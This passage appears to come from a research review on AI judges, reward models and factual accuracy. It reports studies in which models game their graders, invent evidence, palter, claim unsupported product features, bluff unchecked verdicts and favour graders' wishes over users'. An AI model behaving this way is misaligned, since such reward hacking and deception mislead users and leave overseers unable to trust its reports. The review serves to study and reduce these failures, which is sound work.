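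SimpleQA doesn't need an "unproven" grade because it excludes the questions that would call for one. That makes sense for a test, but people ask chatbots many unsettled questions, and a developer who wants to reward good answers to those has no reference answer to give the judge. If the developer uses a reward model or a reference-free judge instead, an unsourced claim passes or fails on how plausible it looks.

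A judge with a document can at least report that the document does not support the claim, which is closer to a newsroom's "Unfounded" rating. But with only two labels, it gives the same verdict when the log contradicts the claim by listing 26,500 as when the log has no entry for 2019. A newsroom would call the claim false in the first case and unproven in the second.

The rating scheme in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) does have a label for unproven claims. People researched each sentence online, following much the same process as an AI rater, and chose between "Inaccurate", "Unsupported", "Disputed" and "Accurate". But under the instructions, a claim also counted as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicted it. Read literally, that rule makes the 41,000 figure "Accurate" when the library's records are lost, which is the reverse of PolitiFact's burden of proof. Raters could also say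 that they couldn't confidently assess a sentence, but the researchers asked them to try not to.

In CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools*, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar argue that AI companies' tests rarely measure what matters in a newsroom. At a workshop they describe, 23 journalists named fact-checking as one of six tasks that a news benchmark should cover. The participants also found it hard to turn newsroom tasks into a general test because editorial contexts vary so much.

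### What a source document adds

In October 2026, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak of the company Hosho published *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, which measures how much seeing the source helps an AI judge. They ran the same judge twice on the same answers, once with the material the answers were supposed to follow and once without it. They used seven public datasets in which people or programs had already identified the errors.

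In one example from their data, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system found three passages and replied that they did not allow it to determine the cost. The reply sounded careful and honest, and the judge found nothing wrong with it in three readings without the passages. When given the passages, the judge pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, so the reply was wrong.

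Kumar and colleagues' cleanest result comes from 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag. Random guessing would score 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but every judge scored far higher with the document than any judge did without it.

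They found the same pattern in RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people had marked each error. They scored the judges with F1, which combines the share of errors a judge finds with the share of its flagged errors that are real. The three judges scored 0.185 to 0.217 without the source and 0.336 to 0.476 with it.

On a larger sample of 562 marked errors, Gemini found 366 (65%) without the source and 514 (91%) with it. This result is less certain because a second model had to decide whether each complaint referred to a marked error. When the researchers instead checked whether the text quoted in a complaint overlapped a marked error, the advantage disappeared, with Gemini finding 95% without the source and 92% with it. However, this method gives credit for quoting the right words even if the complaint about them is wrong, and a judge without the source quotes a lot of text.

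The judges without a source were mostly too suspicious. On answers with no errors, they flagged 73% to 80% of the text as wrong. On a set of news summaries, Gemini flagged 93% of the false sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. When it had the article, it flagged 31% of the correct ones. So a judge without evidence doesn't always accept plausible claims. These judges had instructions to look for defects and flagged nearly everything, and a judge with different instructions might be too lenient. Either way, a judge without evidence has trouble telling true claims from false ones.

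A document helps only if it is the right one. Kumar and colleagues replaced the source with a document of the same kind and length that belonged to another question. The judge found 76% of the marked errors with the wrong document, compared with 61% with no document, but its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the true source, it found 92% of the errors and raised 7.5 false alarms. The wrong document seems to have made the judge flag more of everything, including some real errors by chance. A judge given the neighboring town's lending log might reject 41,000 for much the same reason, but it would also reject the true figure.

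Giving the judge a correct reference can also make it less accurate. On the news summaries, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.769 when it saw only the article. Accuracy fell to 0.618 when it also saw a good summary written by a person, and to 0.552 when it saw only that summary, no better than with neither text. There are many acceptable ways to summarize an article, and the judge apparently treated true sentences as errors when the reference summary left them out. On questions with one right answer, accuracy was 0.919 with the reference, 0.852 with background knowledge and 0.645 with neither. Part of that advantage is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference. A reference therefore suits the library question, which has one right answer, but not a request for a history of the library, which has many.

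The source helped very little with dialogue and summaries of long documents, and it made the judge worse by 7 to 11 points on two sets of translations from English. The researchers wrote down 83 predictions before running the tests, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the bar they had set. Most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed, so the measurements deserve more weight than the theory.

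### When the record has a gap

Even a judge with the right documents may not read them closely if it also has a record that appears to settle the claim. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) studied this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* For example, the library might issue a corrected annual report that the council's list of corrections does not mention. A judge with both reports and the list could identify the new version, or it could rely on the list.

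Their test used RFCs, the numbered documents that set technical standards for the internet. The official index records which RFC has replaced which, so the researchers knew the right answers without labeling anything. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote an answer that cited the old document even though it had been replaced. They also wrote matched correct answers. Some of these cited an old document that a newer one had updated but not replaced, to catch judges that penalize anything old.

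The researchers gave the judge the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, after removing any sentence in the abstracts that said one had replaced the other. In some runs the judge also received a line from a record. When the record was complete, four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, but a simple lookup would have done the same. The researchers then deleted half the links, so that the record listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught with only the two texts, and with the faulty record presented in different ways.

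| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | As an unverified note | With a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the record than without it. A second random selection of deleted links, which shared half its cases with the first, gave the same result. The judges passed most of the missed answers without comment.

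The third column of numbers matters most for unproven claims. "No replacement recorded" was true of the record, but a replacement could still have existed. The judges did much worse with this statement than with the texts alone, as if they took a missing entry as evidence that nothing had changed. A person can make the same mistake with the library's list of corrections.

The warning helped three of the judges, though for Claude the change was too small to be statistically clear with only 24 cases. But it also led GPT-5.5 to wrongly flag eight of the 48 documents that were updated but still valid. GPT-5.5 had flagged none of these with the plain record, and eight with no record. With the warning, it seems to have gone back to relying on the texts instead of weighing the two kinds of evidence.

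The reply form had no option for reporting a conflict, which may explain some of the judges' failures to report one. When the researchers added that option, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faults, but none of the other judges used it more than three times. The test covers one kind of error in one collection, and Shah and colleagues do not claim to know why the judges behaved this way.

### When the reference contradicts the judge

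Judges can also trust the supplied evidence too little. In *Judging Against the Reference*, published in January 2026, Lee, Hwang and colleagues gave 13 judges deliberately wrong reference answers. The judges were told to grade by the reference, so they were supposed to pass answers that matched it and fail the rest.

The researchers took questions from four datasets and replaced each reference answer in one of two ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type, so the reference for a question about a great goalkeeper might change from Gianluigi Buffon to someone who never played football. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer, such as another goalkeeper. The judge graded one answer that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement.

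On science questions with random swaps of the reference answers, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell to 36.2%. Half of the answers matched their references, so a judge could reach 50% by rejecting everything. The biggest failures came when the judge rejected an answer that agreed with the swapped reference.

The judges could follow the procedure well enough when the reference matched their own answer. The drop almost disappeared when the researchers used the judge's own wrong answer as the reference. The drop was larger when the new reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. These results suggest that judges override the reference when they are highly confident in a different answer.

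In this experiment the judges' beliefs were usually right and the references were wrong. A judge that rejects a random name as a great goalkeeper isn't following its instructions, but it is right about the facts. Overriding the reference does harm when the reference is true and surprising. If a test included McPhee's story of the balloon bomb and the reactor, a judge that rated the story implausible could fail a model that got it right, even if the judge had been given a confirmed reference. The reference is most useful in these cases, because general knowledge suggests the wrong answer.

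The danger is smaller for the library. Hardly any judges will have a firm belief about a small town's e-book loans, so they will probably accept the reference, whether it is right or wrong. This may help explain why the judges in the RFC study readily followed a faulty record, although the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models.

Newer judges did much better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points across the eight comparisons. Qwen-3-30B lost up to 49.3 points, but the version that reasons before answering lost at most 13.8. The paper calls the problem a fundamental limitation of language-model judges, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Better prompts only partly helped GPT-4o. A firmer instruction to follow the reference cut its loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2, although reasoning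 helped a little with plausible swaps.

### Confident and hedged wording

A grader without evidence can still judge an answer by its wording. Hosking and colleagues asked models to write some answers in an authoritative style and others in a cautious one. Crowdworkers then looked for factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

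| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' sample had only about 60 answers per style, so their percentages are rough, but the gap for assertive answers is far too wide to be explained by the small sample. In a separate part of the study, raters who gave overall scores took off the most for refusals and much less for factual errors.

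*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested how a reward model scored different ways of beginning an answer to a question about a capital city. Plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones such as "I'm sure it's" 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" −1.86. In the human preferences behind this reward model, people had marked down hedged answers slightly but had not favored confident phrases over plain statements. Readers may not need the extra confidence, since a plain statement such as "The town library lent 41,000 e-books" already sounds sure. In another experiment, people relied on plain answers about as often as on emphatic ones, nearly 90% of the time.

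The bias persists in recent reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the top model in a leading ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers and left the wrong answers unhedged. On average, this reduced the rate at which the reward models preferred the correct answer by 22.6 percentage points. On a broad exam of academic knowledge, the top-ranked model chose the hedged correct answer over an unhedged wrong one only 46% of the time. The oldest of the five, the reward model from the 2024 study, had the smallest drop, at 9.4 points, while the drops for the four newer models ranged from 22.6 to 30.6 points.

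When both answers are wrong, a good grader should prefer the one that expresses doubt. These graders mostly did the opposite, but on a set of questions with especially believable wrong answers, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time.

Fein and colleagues also found a fairly simple repair. They averaged the model's internal activity for hedged answers and subtracted the average for plain ones, which gave a direction **p** that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activity **h** before the model computed its score:

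**h**′ = **h** − (**p** · **h**) **p**

The hedging penalty fell below two points for every model, and average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. The oldest model ended up slightly favoring hedged answers.

Tone can bias AI graders even when they have a reference answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five LLM judges reference answers along with plain, confident and hedged versions of the same reply. When correct answers were hedged, a small Llama judge's accuracy on them fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while a much larger Llama judge's accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges given the same task went by correctness and showed no such bias. This is compatible with the results from crowdworkers, who had no reference answer and had to rely more on tone.

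Some developers now instruct graders not to penalize honest doubt. SimpleQA's prompt allows hedging around a correct answer, and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a grader instructed to ignore linguistic cues. However, a wrong guess with a warning attached then gets the same grade as a confident error.

Readers benefit from well-placed hedges. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI partner's wrong statements when they were unhedged. When the researchers hedged only the wrong statements, acceptance of them fell to 34%, while acceptance of correct statements stayed about the same. When the system placed the hedges itself, it sometimes hedged correct statements, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%, although the differences in that part of the study were not statistically significant.

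Graders can also penalize hedges deliberately, because a model can avoid being wrong by never committing to a claim. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, sets a limit on uncertain phrases based on the description's length and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each extra one. Five extra hedges reduce the reward by about 39%. The penalty applies whether or not the doubt was justified, so a model that is honestly unsure about many details of a picture loses as much reward as one that hedges to fool the judge.

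## Does rewarding plausibility train models to make convincing false claims?

A grader that accepts believable errors makes a test less accurate. If developers also train a model on that grader's scores, the errors can multiply, because training makes whatever the grader accepts more common. Base models confabulate before any grader has scored them, so false claims in a trained model are weak evidence that the training caused them. An experiment has to compare the same model before and after training, using a check that the grader has no access to.

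### A model trained on its own verdicts

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) made this comparison with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model answered school mathematics problems several times each and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou also checked every final answer against the correct number but did not use the results in training.

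On a test of 1,319 problems, the judge accepted 72% of the answers before training and 94% afterward, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer in a fixed format without working through the problem first. The same model solves 93% of these problems when it judges by working out its own answer.

The gap between acceptance and accuracy follows from the judge's two kinds of error. Its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of right answers it rejects. So

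acceptance = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

and subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

The table applies this to 1,000 answers, using the judge's error rates in the mildest of Zhou's three runs.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 209 | about 200 |
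| Right answers accepted | 201 | 193 |
| Wrong answers | 791 | about 800 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 515 | 725 |
| All answers accepted | 716 | 918 |
| Gap (accepted minus right) | 507 | 718 |

Most of the gap existed before training, because the judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers. Training raised that share to 91%. The final gap averaged 73.5 percentage points over the three runs.

The gap between the share of answers the judge accepts and the share that are correct can't exceed the share that are wrong, so it is small when a model is usually right. When Zhou let the models reason before answering, they got 76% to 88% of the problems right at the start, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions and the study's only test of general knowledge, 89% of the model's answers were truthful at the start, and after training the judge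 accepted slightly fewer answers than were true. The gap could be larger for figures such as a library's lending total, because reasoning won't recover a number the model never learned, but Zhou didn't test questions of that kind.

### Were the errors more convincing, or the judge more lenient?

The same model wrote the answers and judged them, so training might have made it a more lenient judge. To rule this out, Zhou had the untrained model judge both sets of answers. On a sample of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The number of wrong answers had barely changed. After training, the accepted wrong answers had tidy working and bad arithmetic. They were also shorter on average than before, so padding can't explain the higher acceptance rate.

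Other judges also accepted more of the new errors, although they had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, if all three must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

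One judge on a panel may catch an error that another misses, but using three judges from different companies helped less than it should have because they tended to accept the same wrong answers. They unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, when about 497 would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated. When Zhou then used the panel's unanimous approval as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

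Zhou also ran a control that rewarded answers for matching the correct number and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose by three points, and the gap moved by less than one. When the reward was the judge's approval, acceptance rose by 14 points in the same comparison and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from what Zhou rewarded, not from the training method.

Selecting answers can have the same effect without any training. Zhou used the judge to select from 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems. Compared with taking a single program, this widened the gap from 20 to 59 points, while the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose from 27% to 29%.

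### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to work out each problem itself and to reject answers when uncertain, but this did not help much. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in the 128-problem sample. Zhou then made it write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was judging, and counted an answer as accepted only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the proposed answer throughout. On the full test, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer did about equally well and still accepted 97% of the right answers.

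A judge that independently works out its own answer accepts a wrong one only if it has made the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't be higher than its own error rate, which was 7% here. The observed false-positive rate was 71.9%, so the judge must have been influenced by the answer it was shown.

The method also prevented the inflation when used as a reward. In three training runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. However, the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

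This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem. On the coding problems, answering first reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 points to 23 but increased the gap for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge from 59 to 64. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count roughly measures a model's size.) Part of the benefit may also come from letting the judge write out more reasoning. In a later set of runs, the judge that answered first could use up to 2,048 tokens for its solution, while the ordinary judge had 256.

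Making the judge commit to its own figure would not help much with the library's e-books, because the judge would be guessing. It would reject 41,000 unless its guess happened to match, and it would almost certainly reject the true figure of 26,500 as well. This would stop rewarding believable numbers, but rewarding the right number requires the lending log.

The inflation does not always appear. When Zhou repeated the training with Gemma-3-12B, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs but not in the other two. The effect was weaker with a Llama model whose judging was strict to begin with.

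### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training also makes a model's errors more convincing to people. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

For the reading task, they trained the model with two different reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of its tests. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote two or three simple tests of their own.

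They then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 students with programming experience for the code. The evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more when they were right. They could consult the story, but at about 5,000 tokens it was too long to read in three minutes. Wen and colleagues measured how often the evaluators accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

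| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on verdicts about arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Code, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness hardly changed. The evaluators worked at least as hard as before. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones.

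On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but before RLHF the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, one wrong answer about open-access publishing came with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The model's programs were also harder to read after RLHF, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the model wrote for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3%, and its cleaner layout made the mistake easier to find.

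Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. These models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people much less often. On the reading questions, their arguments were generally unconvincing because the reward did nothing to improve them, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

### The dispute over the reading task

The training in this study differed from ordinary RLHF, though many readers took the results as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model saw only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. For most questions, that was too little to work out the answer. The reward models saw only the question, the two options and the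 argument, and none of the story.

The model could therefore do little better than guess, and the grader could not tell a good guess from a bad one, so training could only improve how good the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave the full story to both the model and the grader. This required a newer model that could handle longer texts, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with about 50%, the same as guessing, after training in the original study.

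The missing text does not fully explain why accuracy fell as the reward rose. When the researchers used the shortened stories again but kept the newer model and the reasoning step, accuracy was much lower than with the full stories, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning step must therefore have made some difference, but the researchers did not test the two separately. They also did not repeat the human evaluations, the other reading experiment or the code experiment. About 30% of the programming problems had also been cut short, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect on code.

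Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose. They argued that real raters with little time can't check a long source either, and that earlier studies of human oversight had also given judges less information than the model they were judging. They added that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. Chandna and colleagues pointed out that the paper had mentioned none of this, and that the judges in the earlier studies had other aids.

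The reply is reasonable about the grader, since many real raters judge an answer without opening the source, and the experiment shows what a model can learn from them. The reply is less convincing about the model, which had to answer questions about stories it had mostly not seen. The result is therefore better evidence about training a model with missing information and a grader who doesn't check the source than about RLHF in general.

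The two sides disagree less about the mechanism than about the size of the effect. A grader without the story can reward an argument only for how it sounds, while a grader with the story may notice that a quotation is invented or that the chosen answer is wrong. A model that can read the story then gains by being right. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial products trained on users' reactions. But they doubt that the effect is as large as Wen and colleagues reported.

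### Claims about products nobody has described

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues tested what a shopping assistant tells a customer who wants a particular feature, such as an 8K screen. The assistant has a table that lists the cheapest product as having the feature, lists it as lacking the feature, or doesn't specify. They compared a small model, Llama-3-8B, before and after RLHF that rewarded customer satisfaction at the end of the conversation.

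| What the table said | Assistant claimed the feature was there | Said it was unknown | Claimed it was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

When the table had no information about a feature, the assistant went from usually admitting this to usually claiming the feature was there. Some of those claims might be true, like the resident's lucky guess about the library, but the assistant had no basis for any of them. Claims that contradicted the table also became far more common.

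RLHF made the assistant less likely to say that a feature was missing when the table listed it or left it unspecified. Customers like good news, so the reward discouraged this error but encouraged false claims that a feature was present.

The model's probabilities might have become less accurate, or its claims might have stopped following them. Liang and colleagues' Bullshit Index, 1 − |*r*|, helps distinguish these cases because *r* compares the model's claims with its own probabilities, not with the truth. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability that each of five televisions has the feature and a 10% probability for each of five others. If it claims the feature only for the first five, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims the feature for four of the others, *r* drops to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67, although its probabilities have not changed.

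The index rose by about 0.29 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still mostly tracked the truth but was no longer committed to reporting it. Since the index compares two kinds of output, the result shows only that the two became less closely related.

Liang and colleagues used a language model to label paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. By its labels, paltering became more common and more harmful after RLHF. The researchers scored each purchase from 1, for a suitable product at the lowest price, to −1, for an unsuitable one. Paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 in this score before RLHF and 0.89 afterward, a larger drop than the 0.53 for unsupported claims. A fact-checker who went through an answer that palters sentence by sentence might find nothing false in it.

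These results come from small, older models in an invented shop, where a larger language model played the customers whose satisfaction was the reward. On two broader sets of questions, the four kinds of misleading rhetoric increased by only 4% to 10%, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop. The human raters also agreed only weakly, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes the rhetoric figures less reliable, but it matters less for the 84.5%, which depends on comparing a specific claim with a table.

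### Feedback after the outcome is known

The customers in this experiment rated the assistant before using the product, so their ratings depended on what the assistant had told them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed asking for the rating later.

Suppose a customer buys the cheapest television after the assistant says it has an 8K screen. The purchase is worth 1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false. The customer thinks the claim is 95% likely to be true, so the purchase seems to be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If only 30% of such televisions have the screen, it is actually worth 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 on average. A more confident claim can raise the apparent value without changing the actual average value. The assistant's reward depends on the apparent value if satisfaction is measured at the end of the conversation, and on the actual value if it is measured after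 the television arrives.

Letting people make bad purchases to train a model would be slow and unfair to them, so the researchers simulated the outcomes. A language model played the customer, chose a product, learned whether the product met the requirement, and only then gave its rating. This is a form of verification because the outcome did not depend on what the assistant had claimed about the product.

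The researchers then tested the trained assistants on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the product met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
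| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants about equally before they learned the outcome. A developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant, even though the first one's customers did worse than if they had bought nothing (scored as 0).

This approach works best when the truth comes out soon and affects the person giving the rating. A shopper finds out about a missing feature when the product arrives, but someone given the wrong figure for how many e-books the library lent in 2019 may repeat it for years without noticing.

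### Rewarding persuasion directly

Satisfaction is only a rough measure of whether a model is believed. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded belief directly in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. Their models played a prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, using a fixed list of evidence, and another language model played a juror. The reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of voting to convict, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

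Against a juror who started at 10%, the prosecutor's average gain rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for another. The number of invented pieces of evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six. Training against a stubborn juror seems to have encouraged this, since a model trained that way fabricated evidence in nearly every trial, compared with 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror. The trained models also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, neither of which was part of their training.

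Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. Training rewarded any method that persuaded the juror, and inventing evidence was among the most effective.

Wei and colleagues then asked models from different stages of training whether invented claims were true, while showing them the evidence list. Models from later in training wrongly accepted more of them. So some of the fabrication was probably not deliberate, in the sense that the model could not pick out the false claim even when asked directly. Any given version of the model also found fabrications from later in training easier to spot. This differs from Zhou's result, where errors became harder to detect, and it suggests that training makes fabrications only as convincing as the grader requires. One weakness of the study is that the same language model played the juror and counted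 the fabrications.

The pattern appears with other simulated audiences. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win sales, votes and social media engagement. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. Engagement rose by 7.5%, while disinformation nearly tripled. The models became more deceptive even when explicitly instructed to stay truthful.

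The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people and then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Both methods worked by getting the models to supply more information, and where they increased persuasion, they also reduced accuracy. People can't check every specific claim they hear in a conversation, so invented details may persuade them as well as true ones.

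### When does an unchecked claim pay?

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out how large the reward for an unchecked claim has to be before a model learns to bluff. In one of their experiments, a model reviews a short program. It can say "correct", which earns a reward *b* without being checked, even when the program has a bug and the answer is a bluff. It can also say "buggy" and give an input as evidence, which earns *r* if a checker confirms that the program fails on that input.

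If the model's failing inputs work with probability *p*, an honest attempt earns *p* × *r* on average and the bluff earns *b*. Honesty should therefore survive when

*p* × *r* ÷ *b* > 1

One of their models found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1 ÷ 0.735, or about 1.36, times the reward for an unchecked "correct". They tested the rule on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, although some runs moved toward bluffing before they recovered.

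Just below the threshold, the checker affected whether the model collapsed into bluffing. In one set of logic puzzles, with the ratio at 0.95, all four checked runs ended with 68% to 85% honest verdicts. Four other runs rewarded the honest verdict at random, with the same average reward at the start, and all four collapsed into bluffing. The checker gave the model more reward as its attempts improved, while the random reward did not increase with improvement.

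Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily also caused errors. At a ratio of 3, two models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs and called the rest buggy. In one case, the model had collapsed into bluffing, but the researchers could still read the right answer from its internal activity. This fits with the shopping assistant, whose claims changed more than its probabilities did. The models were all small, and the researchers chose tasks where they could easily set the reward for the unchecked claim. That reward is harder to set when it depends on a human rater's preferences.

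A reward can also check one part of an answer while the rest only has to seem plausible. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical model that was rewarded only for its final answers. Its correctness score rose by 0.60, but its factual support score fell by 0.43. The average over five qualities still rose from 3.42 to 3.65, so the average alone would not have revealed the decline.

### How general is the effect?

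DeVilling (2025) takes the strongest view in *The Polite Liar*, arguing that confident fabrication is a structural result of RLHF. He reasons that human raters reward fluent, complete answers and mark down "I don't know", so truth has no influence on the reward. His argument is philosophical and relies on examples and earlier studies.

The experiments support a weaker claim. Raters know some facts and can check others, so truth usually has some influence on their preferences. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, a reward model trained on human preferences greatly raised accuracy once it could see the story. The damage can also be much smaller outside the training task. On a general test of hallucination, where higher scores are better, the shopping assistant trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43, compared with 0.44 for the original model. The trained assistant also did slightly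 worse on tests of privacy and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them).

Most of these training experiments used small open models, with 14 billion parameters or fewer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) instead studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents in which its graders wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. They then measured how far the copies followed each side, and the copies often followed the graders. The test did not measure false claims, but a model that behaves this way would probably give a grader plausible answers if it had learned that the grader couldn't check them.

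## Does rewarding claims that were checked against evidence make models more factual?

If a grader can't distinguish true claims from believable ones, the obvious remedy is to give it evidence and reward only what the evidence supports. This is simple when a question has one right answer. Zhou's control run, which compared each answer with the correct number, showed almost no inflation. But a reply to a request such as "Tell me about the town library" may contain thirty claims, some true and some false, so researchers check each claim separately and use the results as a reward.

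### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose a model replies, "The town library opened in 1911, moved to Mill Street in 1974 and lent 41,000 e-books in 2019. It is the heart of the community." A checking program goes through four steps:

1. A language model splits the reply into short claims that make sense on their own, such as "The town library moved to Mill Street in 1974." It leaves out the last sentence, which is an opinion.
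2. The program searches for evidence about each claim, either in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or on the web.
3. A language model reads each claim alongside the search results and marks it as supported or unsupported.
4. The program computes precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports.

If the search confirms both dates but finds nothing about e-books, the precision is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67.

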